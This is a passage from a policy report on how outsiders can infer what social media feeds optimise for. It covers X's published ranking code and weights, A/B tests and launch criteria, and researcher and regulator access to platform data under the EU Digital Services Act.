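The two posts from the beginning show how little a feed can reveal about its goal. Post A has a 0.10 probability of a like and a 0.002 probability of a reply. Post B has 0.04 and 0.008. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of w, B ranks first when

0.04 + 0.008w > 0.10 + 0.002w

0.006w > 0.06

w > 10

An outsider who sees B first therefore learns only that w is greater than 10. More posts would narrow the range. If post C has probabilities of 0.07 and 0.003, it outranks A only when w is greater than 30. A feed in the order B, A, C would mean that w is between 10 and 30. Thousands of such comparisons could determine w quite precisely.

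But all of this assumes the outsider knows the predicted probabilities, which platforms do not publish. An outsider could estimate them from how often people in general reply to a post, but the platform's prediction is for one particular user. If w is 15 and the outsider estimates B's reply probability at 0.005 instead of 0.008, the same calculation wrongly gives w > 20. A hidden multiplier also shifts the result. If B comes from an account the user does not follow and the platform multiplies B's score by 0.75, B ranks first only when w is above 17.5.

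Collecting more data from the feed does not let outsiders separate the weights from the predictions. A system with half the reply weight and twice the predicted reply probabilities would give every post the same score as the original, so the two systems would always produce identical feeds. Outsiders need another source for either the weights or the predictions, such as the code.

Entirely different goals can also produce the same order. A platform that ranks by expected viewing time, and predicts 20 seconds for post A and 35 seconds for post B, would also put B first. Researchers can only distinguish this goal from one based on replies by using posts that people watch for a long time without replying, or reply to without watching for long. Launch metrics, which companies use to decide which changes to keep after an A/B test, are even harder to infer. Two companies could both use a reply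 weight of 27, one to bring people back more often and the other to encourage conversations between friends. Their feeds might be identical until the next A/B test, when the companies would keep different changes.

### Separating users from the ranking

People's behaviour and the feed influence each other, so a donated history full of football videos might come from a football fan or from someone who kept watching what the system offered. Talal Rahwan, a researcher in Ibrahim's team, told PsyPost in *TikTok disproportionately served anti-Democratic videos during the 2024 election, study finds* that this ambiguity had been a persistent problem in the team's earlier work on YouTube. TikTok suited them better because its algorithm selects nearly everything in the For You feed.

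*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, notes that artificial accounts can reveal an algorithm's baseline because no real user's activity obscures it. But the algorithm has still learned from millions of real users. If Republican videos hold viewers' attention longer, a system that maximises viewing time may recommend them more often to a new account, even if nobody at the company intended a political effect.

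Users also adapt to what they think the algorithm does, so the same click can mean different things under different algorithms. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) points out that some people click "like" to steer future recommendations, so a rise in likes after a ranking change may mean that users are less satisfied and are trying to correct their recommendations.

*Why am I seeing this?* (2025) proposes inferring a platform's recommender from its users' behaviour. Researchers assume that the platform uses a particular recommender, train a model of its users on that assumption and test how well the model predicts actions that were not in its training data. They repeat this for other recommenders and prefer the one that gives the best predictions. The method needs no record of what the platform recommended. However, it can only compare recommenders that the researchers thought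 of, and it cannot distinguish between two that lead users to behave in the same way. It is also hard to check, because few datasets contain both a platform's algorithm and a large amount of real user behaviour.

### Are outcomes enough?

Some people would reply that regulators do not need to know a platform's optimisation goal. The Digital Services Act is meant to protect people from harm, and a reply weight of 27 harms nobody by itself. If 6% of the videos recommended to people in a crisis concern self-harm and the limit is 2%, the feed fails, whatever it maximises. An outcome limit applies equally to platforms with different formulas, still applies when a company changes its weights, and lets the company choose the cheapest way to comply. The Commission's investigation of TikTok supports this view, since one official said the Commission's tests had not really needed the exact algorithm.

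Independent testing works well when people agree on what to measure, but agreement is harder to reach for elections. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, asked researchers and civil society groups how they would judge real cases. They often considered measurements from the platform insufficient to show a risk, but some thought it would be too demanding to require proof of an effect outside the platform, such as a changed election result. Marsh also warns that regulators may concentrate on risks that are easy to measure at the expense of more serious ones. Knowing what a platform optimises for does not solve either problem, though it may help regulators decide where to look.

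A stronger reply is that outcomes can show that harm occurs, but not why. The 6% could come from ranking for viewing time, from how the software picks candidates or from users' searches. Outsiders can therefore use an exposure figure to contradict an assessment that denies the problem, but not to confirm one that blames users' searches.

Outcomes also reveal little about what will happen when the company next changes a weight. Regulators could test again, and automation would reduce the work this currently takes. Mosnar and colleagues spent about nine person-months over five months repeating the earlier TikTok audits, partly because the original code was incomplete or unavailable. Each new test would find a problem only after users had been exposed to it.

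Finally, a regulator cannot tell from an outcome alone which change would help. Suppose that reducing the weight on viewing time would lower exposure from 6% to 5.5%, while picking more varied candidates would lower it to 1.5%. A company could make the first change and truthfully report an improvement. If the regulator had set a clear limit of 2%, it could reject that change and keep demanding others until one worked. Without a limit, it could not know that the company had passed over a far better option. Outsiders could not find that option with a browser extension, because an extension cannot change how the platform picks candidates.

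## What would access to code, ranking weights and internal experiments add?

People who see only a feed cannot separate a platform's ranking weights from its predictions. The platform's code could help, since it should contain the ranking formula. X has published much of its code, and Bekavac and Mayer audited the September 2025 release to find out how much it reveals. Of the 176 algorithm audits in a 2025 review they cite, only one had inspected source code, and it dealt with news apps.

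### Tracing decisions back from the timeline

The release runs to about 615,000 lines, spread over dozens of services that exchange data. Even someone who read all of it would miss the settings that X keeps elsewhere. Bekavac and Mayer therefore worked backwards from what users see:

1. They listed the components that X's own statements describe as live or recently changed.
2. They started at the code that assembles the For You timeline and followed its connections to each of those components.
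3. They checked that the timeline can actually reach the component, and set it aside if not.
4. They traced every signal the component uses back to its origin, inside the release or outside it.
5. They classified the component and recorded anything missing as a "dead-end".

The check in step 3 helps auditors avoid treating unused code as evidence. When X rebuilt the For You feed in 2025, it left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. The new feed never calls them, but they still refer to 36 settings that the 2025 release does not define, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who only searched for suspicious words could have accused X of suppressing competitors based on this unused code. However, the check follows the connections in the published code, and X may run something different.

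The classification has four levels.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example from X |
|---|---|---|
| I: fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The formula that converts an account's reputation to a scale of 0 to 100 |
| II: parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X runs it with | The factor that lowers the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow |
| III: interface only | That the software calls a component, and what it gets back | The component that attaches labels from Grok, X's language model |
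| IV: opaque | Only a name | The internal table of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra routes into the feed |

### One reply's route to the feed

To illustrate the method, Bekavac and Mayer trace a reply by a user with a paid blue checkmark on its way to someone who does not follow that user. About 35 sources can supply posts from outside a person's network. This stage is class II because settings that X has not published determine which sources run and how many posts each contributes. A class I stage then applies fixed rules, which remove the reply if it is more than 48 hours old or the viewer has already seen it. In the next stage, which is class III, other services supply the author's verification status, a score for how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched them on, Grok's labels.

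When a post is a reply from an account the viewer does not follow, both default 0.75 multipliers apply and the reply keeps 0.5625 of its score (0.75 × 0.75). To match an original post from an account the viewer follows, it would need a starting score about 1.8 times as high (1 ÷ 0.5625). But X can override both multipliers on its servers. The main ranking model, which supplies the predictions, also runs outside the released code, and the release does not contain the information needed to calculate the starting score.

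After scoring, four filters can remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The software then combines the remaining posts with about twenty other modules, such as advertisements. All the code for one of these modules, a video carousel, is missing.

### Thirty weights of zero

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead-ends in the code that the feed uses. The most important one for the optimisation goal concerns the ranking weights. The release names 30 weights, each with a default value of 0.0. With those defaults every post would score zero, so the real values must come from somewhere else.

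The ranges that the code allows are hardly more informative. Twenty-two weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so a reader cannot tell whether the predicted reaction helps or hurts a post. Eight others have a fixed direction. For example, the weight on a predicted report cannot be positive, and five weights on viewing time cannot be negative.

The release therefore shows which reactions X predicts but not which ones it rewards. It still helps outsiders make more precise requests. Someone who suspects that X favours paying users could ask for the scores of otherwise identical posts with the author's verification switched on and off. A company would find it harder to answer that with a general description than a request for "information about the algorithm".

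### How language models make ranking harder to inspect

In its 2025 release, X added Grok to its labelling of posts. If X switches this on, each post gets 13 annotations, including whether it is spam or "low quality" and whether it leans left or right. An auditor can read the code that removes a post labelled as spam. But the release includes neither Grok's instructions nor a definition of spam, so outsiders cannot tell how a post gets the label or how many harmless posts are removed.

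Label names are poor evidence of what the labels mean. Bekavac and Mayer give the example of Muse, a personal assistant made by Meta, whose "safety blocklist" included the websites of the BBC and the New York Times.

A label may have a clear meaning but no effect on the feed. According to a comment in X's code, the political label is used only for statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no use of it for ranking in the released code. However, the software can log how many left-leaning and right-leaning posts it has shown each user, and the release does not show what X does with those logs. To find out, an auditor would have to observe the running system.

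Language models also make results harder to repeat, because they may label the same post differently on each run, whereas an older classifier gives it the same label every time. X uses Grok to label each post once, then stores the label and bases its decisions on it. An auditor who ran Grok again could get a different label, so access to Grok's instructions and trained parameters would not be enough without the stored labels.

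Preferences that used to be explicit rules have moved into trained models. In March 2023, X's published code multiplied the scores of paying, verified authors by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 the multipliers had gone, but verification was still an input to the ranking model, with an unknown effect. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a comment from a German media research institute, argues that X's political preferences have also moved into the model. In this account, the model has learned that posts with many reactions are interesting, which favours populist and right-wing accounts that provoke them. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it by reading the code, because the preference would be in the model's trained parameters.

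X is unlikely to remain an exception. Zuckerberg told investors in early 2026 that Meta was working on merging language models with the recommender systems behind Facebook and Instagram.

### What X released in 2026

In January 2026, X published the code for a rewritten system, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse. X's owner, Elon Musk, promised new code every four weeks with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Researchers said the January code was not transparent in a way that would help anyone understand the platform, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

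The May update included a small trained model that outsiders can run on their own computers. X (2026) said in its notes that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" and now relied on a model built like Grok to learn from each user's history. The notes gave the familiar scoring formula without numerical values.

The numbers came on 13 August, together with the code for filtering posts and for training the ranking model. Antipov lists the weights, which include these:

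| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying or quoting | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

The effect of a ranking weight depends on how likely the user is to take the action it applies to. After some readers concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes, X pointed out the next day that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If a user has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the chance of a like adds 0.025 to the score and the chance of a report takes away about 0.012, less than half as much.

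Publishing the weights would move them from class II to class I on Bekavac and Mayer's scale. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the August code, lists much else that is still missing: the live model's trained parameters, the instructions for the language model that labels posts, and several cutoffs for problem severity, which X replaced with 9.99. The guide is weak evidence by itself, but the same kinds of things were missing from the 2025 release.

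Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026, Musk promised to invite third parties to check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that X's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. To check properly, inspectors would need access to the servers, where they could build the program from the published code and compare it with the one in use. They would have to repeat the check because X could later change the code it runs.

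### Production weights and their history

Someone with inside access could ask for the production weights, the values a company actually uses, instead of relying on the published defaults. These weights show how much each predicted reaction counts, but not why the company chose them. X may give copied links a weight of 20 because they bring in visitors from other services, because copying a link signals real interest, or because it is rare.

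A change history shows what the company adjusts and when. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that the reply weight fell from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5.0 in August 2026. A reply therefore went from counting 27 times as much as a like to ten times as much, which reduces the clear lead of the example post that attracts replies to an exact tie. But outsiders have only two snapshots, more than three years apart. A dated record would show whether X made the cut in one step, and whether it came before an election or after a critical study.

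The record would have to be detailed. Musk stated in 2023 that X would update the algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, yet the repository that Bekavac and Mayer studied received only two substantial updates after its first release. According to Antipov, some settings in the newer code depend on which experiment a user is in. Several sets of weights may be in use at once, so a useful record would give the share of users who had each one.

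Outsiders can also use published weights to test alternatives. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking, trained it on posts about the 2024 US election and simulated how 5,000 posts would spread, half of them linking to low-credibility websites. Switching to the August 2026 weights barely changed the order of posts or the gap in exposure between low-credibility and high-credibility posts. They then tried 2,083 other sets of weights, and about three-quarters made the gap worse.

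Changing how the formula combines predictions worked better. In a weighted sum, a high chance of likes and reposts can make up for a low chance of replies. Li and Gao added a rule that reduces a post's whole score unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes, which they treat as more thoughtful reactions. Low-credibility posts lost up to about 8% of their share of exposure. If this is right, a regulator who asked only for the weights would miss part of the optimisation goal, which also depends on the rule for combining predictions.

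However, these results come from a rebuilt model whose predictions look unlike those of a real platform. It gave the average low-credibility post a 24% chance of a reply, although users typically engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts. X's own model might respond differently to the same weights. The rule also assumes that replies are thoughtful, but many replies on X are angry, and writers could learn to provoke them. X could test this with an experiment, which Li and Gao were unable to run.

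### Why A/B tests are the strongest evidence

The results of past A/B tests show what happened to real users when the company changed the ranking, which weights cannot show. Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence's *Evaluating recommender systems* (2023), a report for the British regulator Ofcom, compares ways of checking whether a design exposes people to harmful content. Counting harmful posts or asking users what they have seen can describe a problem, but an experiment can show how much of it a particular design choice causes.

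In a hypothetical test, a video platform gives one million randomly chosen users a ranking that favours longer videos and leaves another million on the old ranking. The harm being assessed is exposure to videos that promote extreme dieting.

| Average per user | Old ranking | New ranking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent per day | 60.0 minutes | 60.6 minutes | +1% |
| Extreme dieting videos per week | 2.20 | 2.31 | +5% |

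Suppose the test ran in January, when dieting videos are popular, and average exposure in December was 2.00 a week. Someone who compared December only with January under the new ranking would see a 15.5% rise, to 2.31, and attribute all of it to the ranking. But average exposure in the group on the old ranking was 2.20 in January, so most of the rise would have happened anyway. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the 5% difference between 2.20 and 2.31 is the effect of the new ranking, apart from random variation.

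Random variation is where companies have their greatest advantage over outsiders. A few users see dozens of these videos and most see none, so individual figures vary widely. If their standard deviation is 10, the typical random error in the difference between two groups of n users is

10 × √(2 ÷ n)

With a million users in each group, the error is about 0.014, and the measured difference of 0.11 is almost eight times as large. With 2,000 users in each group, the error is about 0.32, which is too large for anyone to detect the effect. Yet launching the new ranking to 50 million people would cause 5.5 million extra views of extreme dieting videos every week.

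### What a launch decision reveals

Drawing on experience of internal audits at Twitter, Belli (2024) writes in *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe's DSA* that companies usually decide whether to launch a change based on A/B tests. These decisions are therefore evidence of what a company values, regardless of its stated goals.

If the company in the example knows both results and launches the change, it has accepted 5% more exposure to the harm in return for 1% more time spent. One decision gives only a lower limit on how much harm it will accept. Others can narrow the range, as in these invented results:

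| Change tested | Time spent | Exposure to harm | Decision | Extra exposure the company accepts for 1% more time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour longer videos | +1% | +5% | Launched | At least 5% |
| Favour reposted videos | +1% | +12% | Rejected | Less than 12% |
| Limit repetition | −1% | −8% | Rejected | At least 8% |

Together, the decisions suggest that the company would accept somewhere between 8% and 12% more exposure in exchange for 1% more time. This estimate assumes that the company weighed only these two results and did so consistently. But it may have rejected the limit on repetition because the limit slowed the app or reduced advertising revenue.

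The table also shows the danger of selective disclosure. If the company hands over only the test of reposted videos, it appears to have turned down extra viewing time to protect its users. The rejected limit on repetition is evidence against this impression, but outsiders cannot detect a rejected change from the feed. They would need a complete list of tests, including those the company stopped early, before choosing which results to request. The completeness of such lists matters because European rules mention A/B tests among the data that researchers may request.

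### Where A/B tests mislead

Many harms develop too slowly for a two-week test to detect. A change to the platform can affect time spent within days, while an eating disorder may take months to develop. A company that ran only short tests could measure its own benefit accurately and miss most of the harm to users.

Small effects can also add up. If each of 20 changes increases exposure to a harm by 0.5%, the company might dismiss each as negligible, but together they increase exposure by about 10.5%. To measure the combined effect, a company can keep a small random group on the old ranking for a year and compare it with everyone else. This works only if the old ranking is safe enough to leave people on. Such a group can be troubling, as when TikTok withheld a safety change from 10% of its American users.

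Effects can also spread from one test group to the other. In the dieting example, users with the new ranking might repost some of the videos to friends who still have the old one. Suppose these reposts account for 0.05 of the 2.20 videos that the old-ranking group sees each week. Without the test, that group would have seen 2.15, so the true effect on the new-ranking group is about 7.4% rather than 5%. A prediction model that learns from the behaviour of both groups can distort the comparison in a similar way. A company can reduce the problem by putting whole clusters of friends in the same group, but its results are then less precise because it has fewer independent units to compare.

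Surveys and scraped samples would miss slow harms too, so these limits don't make A/B tests worse than the alternatives. But a company that reports "no significant increase in harm" should also report how long the test ran, how it defined harm and how it kept the groups apart.

### Launch criteria

A/B results don't show whether anyone at the company looked at the harm. Staff may have known about the 5% increase and accepted it, or the test may never have measured it. Launch criteria can distinguish between these cases. They are the rules that set which metrics a change must improve, which it must not worsen and who can make exceptions.

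If the criteria require an increase in time spent and mention no harms, the launch shows that the company did not consider the harm, which for a risk assessment may be worse than weighing the harm and accepting it. If the criteria cap any increase in the harm at 2%, the launch was an exception that somebody must have approved. Companies can also ignore their written rules, so outsiders should compare the rules with the decisions.

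In the leaked Facebook memo, Zuckerberg's condition was that a safer formula must not noticeably reduce meaningful social interactions, which was close to a launch criterion. This condition probably reveals more about Facebook's priorities than a full list of its ranking weights would have.

### Running the model on chosen inputs

Outsiders could also test a platform's ranking model on posts and user histories of their choice. This would show what the model has learned to favour, including preferences that are not written in the code.

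In the paid checkmark example, suppose an auditor submits the same post twice, changing only the author's verification status. The probabilities are invented, and the weights are those X published in August 2026.

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the checkmark | 0.030 | 0.0050 | 0.040 |
| With the checkmark | 0.030 | 0.0060 | 0.045 |

The checkmark raises the score by 12.5%, although the code contains no multiplier for paying users. The auditor would repeat the comparison for thousands of posts and users to find the average effect. X's current design makes the checkmark's effect fairly easy to isolate, because its model scores each post independently of the others in the batch.

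A difference like this does not prove that X intends to favour paying users, because the model may be correctly predicting that people reply more often to verified accounts. The auditor could check by comparing predicted reply rates with actual ones. If verified authors get more replies than unverified ones only in the predictions, the model has a bias that reduces other users' reach.

The small model that X released in May is a poor substitute for the live one for this work. It has two layers and is mainly meant to show how the parts fit together. A model of a different size, trained on different data, could respond differently to the checkmark. The live model is also still being trained, so auditors would need saved copies from known dates. No matter how many inputs they test, they would learn what the model would recommend but not how people would react to the resulting feed.

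### New experiments designed by outsiders

Past experiments cover only the changes the company chose to test. If it never tried a ranking with less weight on viewing time, it has no result to hand over. New experiments can show what would happen under a different goal and what the trade-offs would be.

With the company's help, researchers could also complete the test of self-harm videos shown to people in a crisis by varying the weight on viewing time and the choice of candidate videos independently. The table repeats the invented figures used earlier for the share of self-harm videos in these users' feeds and adds a version with both changes.

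| | Current choice of candidates | More varied candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Current weight on viewing time | 6% | 1.5% |
| Lower weight on viewing time | 5.5% | 1.2% |

Making both changes does little better than varying the candidates alone, so the company could keep its weight on viewing time and still meet a limit of 2%. Results from one platform might not apply to another. Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence point out that the effect of a design change depends on a platform's users and content, so nobody can rank design choices by risk without considering the platform.

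Companies and outside academics can run internal experiments together, as in the Meta study of the 2020 election. That study led to a dispute because Meta made emergency changes to the ranking used for comparison. To avoid a similar dispute, an agreement for a new study should require the company to keep the comparison ranking fixed or record every change to it, and to let the researchers check how it assigned users to groups.

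Cost is a weaker objection for the companies concerned than for small ones. Pattrn Analytics & Intelligence note that A/B tests need large amounts of data, a testing system and skilled engineers, and conclude that the largest services can manage this. Ethics is a more serious problem, because researchers should not increase anyone's exposure to self-harm videos to see what happens. They would have to test only versions they expect to be safer than the current feed. For riskier questions, some services already use simulations in which bots imitate users. These can show whether a new ranking would recommend more self-harm videos, but not how those videos would affect viewers.

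## What does European law let researchers and auditors see, and what have they obtained?

An experiment on the feeds of people in a crisis needs the company's cooperation, as does nearly everything else that could reveal a launch metric. The *Digital Services Act* can compel some of that cooperation, with the Commission able to demand the most and ordinary users the least. Researchers have had their own scheme since October 2025, but regulators had not approved any requests nearly eleven months after it opened.

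### What users, auditors and regulators may see

Article 27 requires a platform to tell users, in its terms and conditions, the main parameters of its recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A company could comply by writing that replies count for more than likes because they show stronger interest. This would not tell users whether a reply counts twice or 27 times as much as a like, or anything about the launch metric.

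Auditors have much broader access. Under Article 37, the company must give them access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions. The Commission's separate regulation on audits, Delegated Regulation 2024/436, allows them to run tests, including experiments and checks of algorithmic systems. Auditors have to judge whether the company assessed its risks diligently, so they have good grounds to ask for ranking weights, launch criteria and A/B test results. The first auditors made little visible use of these rights. Even if later auditors use them more, the company may remove confidential information from the published audit report, so readers might not see the ranking weights an auditor examined.

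Regulators have the strongest powers. Article 40(1) lets the Commission, and the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company has its EU base, demand the data they need to check compliance. Under Article 40(3), they can also require the company to explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems. That wording covers the optimisation goal at every level. A regulator could ask which metrics the company used to decide last year's ranking launches, then use Article 40(1) to get the test results and check the answer.

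These strong rights come with limits on what the public learns. Regulators may use the data only to monitor and assess compliance, and auditors owe the company confidentiality. Among those with a right to non-public data, only vetted researchers must commit to publishing their results free of charge.

### What vetted researchers can ask for

Article 40(4) gives approved researchers access to data for two purposes: understanding systemic risks in the EU and assessing the measures companies take against them. A request only to find out what TikTok optimises for would probably fail. A request to find out whether the weight TikTok gives to viewing time exposes people in a crisis to more self-harm videos has a much better chance, because it concerns a risk covered by Article 34.

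Recital 13 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples of data that researchers can request, including people's exposure to individual posts, data used to personalise recommendations, and "the results of A/B tests". Researchers had asked for access to A/B tests while the rules were being drafted.

The recital describes these as tests of "new features prior to their deployment", but it calls its list "current examples", and the list is expected to change. Two objections a company could raise therefore seem weak: that a reply weight of 27 instead of 5 is not a new feature, and that leaving a small group on the old ranking after a launch is not testing before deployment. But recitals only guide the interpretation of a law, and no regulator or court has yet had to apply this one to a ranking experiment.

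### Are ranking weights "data"?

The delegated regulation does not mention source code or ranking weights, and neither it nor the Act defines "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms can exploit this gap by treating data as predefined sets of anonymous, aggregated numbers. That definition would cover a table of daily views but exclude a memo setting out launch criteria.

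There are good arguments for reading "data" more widely. Other EU laws, including the Data Governance Act, define data as any digital representation of acts, facts or information, which plainly covers a file of ranking weights. The delegated regulation takes its definition of a secure processing environment from the Data Governance Act. Recital 96 of the *Digital Services Act* also includes "training data and algorithms" among the data that regulators may request where appropriate. Article 40 uses the same word for regulators and, three paragraphs later, for researchers, so a narrower meaning for researchers would be odd.

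The purpose of the access also suggests that researchers should be able to see what a company changed in its recommender system. Article 35 lists adapting that system among the measures against a risk, and researchers can hardly judge whether a company has adapted it adequately if they may see only what users did.

The main counter-argument a company could make is that lawmakers named algorithms in the Act where they meant to cover them, and deliberately gave researchers a narrower right. Only regulators can demand an explanation of a system's logic under Article 40(3), and only the Commission can order access to "databases and algorithms" under Article 72. This argument is more persuasive for source code than for weights, because code is a set of instructions and a weight is a recorded value that the code reads. Twitter, for example, stored its weights in a separate file.

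Even if researchers cannot request the weights directly, they may receive some of them with other data. Article 15 of the delegated regulation requires companies to supply whatever researchers need to understand the data they receive, "such as codebooks, changelogs and architectural documentation". To interpret an A/B test, researchers need to know what differed between the two groups. If one group had a reply weight of 5 and the other had 27, the documentation should include both values.

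The table applies these rules to the kinds of internal platform evidence that are relevant to an optimisation goal. The entries for researchers assume that a regulator has approved the request.

| Evidence | Auditors | Commission | Vetted researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results of past A/B tests | Yes, if relevant to the audit | Yes | Yes |
| Ranking weights and their history | Yes, if relevant to the audit | Yes | Disputed |
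| Launch criteria | Yes, if relevant to the audit | Yes | Disputed |
| Running the live model on chosen inputs | Probably, as a test | Probably | Unclear |
| A new experiment on users | Unclear | Not as a right of access, but a company could offer one as a commitment | No |

The last row matters most for the crisis example. Article 40(4) gives researchers a right only to existing data, so they cannot use it to make TikTok run a new test.

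Researchers would have less to prove about privacy if they requested data about the system rather than its users. Viewing histories are personal data, so applicants need a legal basis for processing them and strong protection against leaks. A list of weights contains no personal data, and the averages from an A/B test with a million users in each group reveal almost nothing about any individual. However, companies would have more reason to object that data about the system are trade secrets.

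### From catalogue to access

A request passes through up to six stages.

1. **Catalogue.** Each company publishes a catalogue of the data it holds and suggests conditions for access.
2. **Application.** Researchers apply through an online portal run by the Commission. They describe the data they want, explain why they need them and set out how they will keep them safe.
3. **Vetting.** The regulator has 80 working days to decide, or longer if it gives reasons. It can consult independent experts.
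4. **Reasoned request.** If the regulator approves, it orders the company to provide the data by a certain date, and publishes a summary on the portal.
5. **Access.** The company either sends the data or lets researchers analyse them in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that logs what they do.
6. **Dispute.** Before giving access, the company can ask the regulator to amend the request. If it disagrees with the regulator's decision, it can ask for mediation and must pay for it.

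Researchers can apply to the regulator in their own country, but that regulator only gives an initial assessment. According to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*, the Digital Services Coordinator of the country where the company is established makes the decision. That country is usually Ireland. According to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher survey report* (2025), the Irish media regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services then designated.

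The regulator also sets the conditions of access, and the company may not add its own. The company cannot forbid standard analysis tools or make researchers delete data early unless the reasoned request provides for this. If the regulator requires a secure environment, it must get documentation showing that researchers will have enough computing power. These rules protect a study of ranking from a company that formally grants access but makes the analysis impractical.

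A contested request could take about 33 weeks, even if the regulator never needs extra time and nobody goes to court. The 80 working days amount to 16 weeks. The Act then gives the company 15 days to seek an amendment and the regulator 15 days to decide, which adds about four weeks. Mediation can add another 13 weeks, with 5 working days for the company to ask for it, 20 to start and 40 to finish. By comparison, X published five successive values for one of its weights in less than four months.

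A slow procedure matters less for research on past changes, as long as the company has kept the records. The delegated regulation contains no general duty to preserve experiments in case a researcher asks for them. Companies must keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years, but these may not include A/B tests that the company didn't use in an assessment.

After approving researchers, the regulator must keep supervising them and can withdraw their access if they stop meeting the conditions, according to Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, a law firm's guide to the Irish procedure. The Mondaq version of the guide says a company that thinks a researcher isn't entitled to any data may have to appeal under Ireland's Broadcasting Act, which has tight deadlines.

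### Justifying a request for unseen data

Applicants must describe the data they want, if possible down to specific attributes, and show that they need them. Because only the company knows which data exist, researchers cannot justify a request without first seeing the data they are requesting.

Suppose a team wants to know whether ranking for viewing time increases exposure to self-harm videos. The best evidence would be an A/B test in which the company changed the weight on viewing time and measured how many of these videos users saw. The team does not know whether the company ever tested a change to that weight, what it called the test or whether it measured exposure. A request for every ranking experiment of the past three years looks disproportionate, but to request a particular one the team would need a name or date that only an insider would have.

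The catalogues are meant to solve this problem, but they can repeat the gaps in a company's risk assessment. Under the European Commission's regulation, companies are to include, in particular, data related to the risks they identified in their assessments. A company that never considered whether its optimisation goal was a risk can also leave that goal out of its catalogue. Catalogues need not be exhaustive, but researchers may also request unlisted data.

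*Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a September 2026 lecture by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. Weller described the catalogues so far as underdeveloped and highly superficial, and said researchers have to imagine what form a platform's non-public data might take. GESIS was about to launch a public monitor of the catalogues.

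Researchers can also look for clues in other sources. X's published code lists the reactions the company predicts, and leaked documents have described particular experiments at Facebook and TikTok. Scott and Jahangir describe a public library of risk assessments and audit reports with an AI search assistant, which makes passing mentions of internal tests easier to find. But relying on such clues favours requests about companies that have already revealed something.

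A two-stage request might work better. The team would first ask for an index of ranking experiments, listing the date, change, metrics and decision for each, and then request the results of the few that relate to self-harm. The index would contain no personal data, but if each stage needs its own application, vetting alone could take 32 weeks.

Successful applications should gradually ease the standoff, because the summary of each reasoned request is public and shows later applicants what they can ask for. This cannot start until a regulator issues the first reasoned request.

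### The first requests

The portal opened on 28 October 2025 and the rules took effect the next day (Agence Europe, *DSA*, 2025). By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said that no researcher had yet obtained access, but that regulators were getting closer to granting it after a difficult start (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Four months later, Weller said that regulators had still approved no applications.

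There is little evidence that the early applicants were asking about optimisation goals. The Commission named illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features as the main subjects of the 49 applications, and did not mention ranking goals or experiments. Some applications may still ask for ranking data, since a study of illegal content could well need it.

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi describe their team's rejected application in detail. The team, two computer scientists and a lawyer from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams spread political content on TikTok before Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied to the Dutch regulator on the day the portal opened, and the Irish regulator turned them down on 19 February 2026.

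The application failed on five of the seven conditions:

- proof that the applicants qualified as vetted researchers;
- independence from commercial interests;
- security and confidentiality;
- the need for the data and for the period requested;
- a plan for publishing results without compromising data protection.

Some of these failures had mundane causes. Both universities employed the researchers full time, but their proof of employment was not in an official language of the Irish authority. The researchers had expected Dutch administrative law to apply, but the decision fell entirely under Irish law. They also applied before the regulators had published much guidance. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported the publication of the Irish guidance on 20 February, the day after the rejection.

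Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame their own preparation and think a high burden of proof is right for such sensitive data. They advise researchers to treat an application as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible but favours large universities. The team failed even though two of its members had taken part in a pilot project on how Article 40 would work in practice. A small research group without legal support would probably do worse.

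The rejection is weak evidence about whether researchers can find out a platform's optimisation goal, because the team did not ask for ranking weights or experiments. It asked for posts, records of sharing outside TikTok, reported content and the company's internal guidelines for enforcing its rules. With these, the researchers could have studied which political content spread and how TikTok moderated it, but they could not have separated the effect of the ranking from that of the candidates' popularity.

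The small number of applications is a problem. Each application covers one platform, so comparing the goals of Facebook, TikTok and YouTube would take three. Researchers who see that nobody has succeeded have little reason to spend months on even one application.

### Public data and the fine on X

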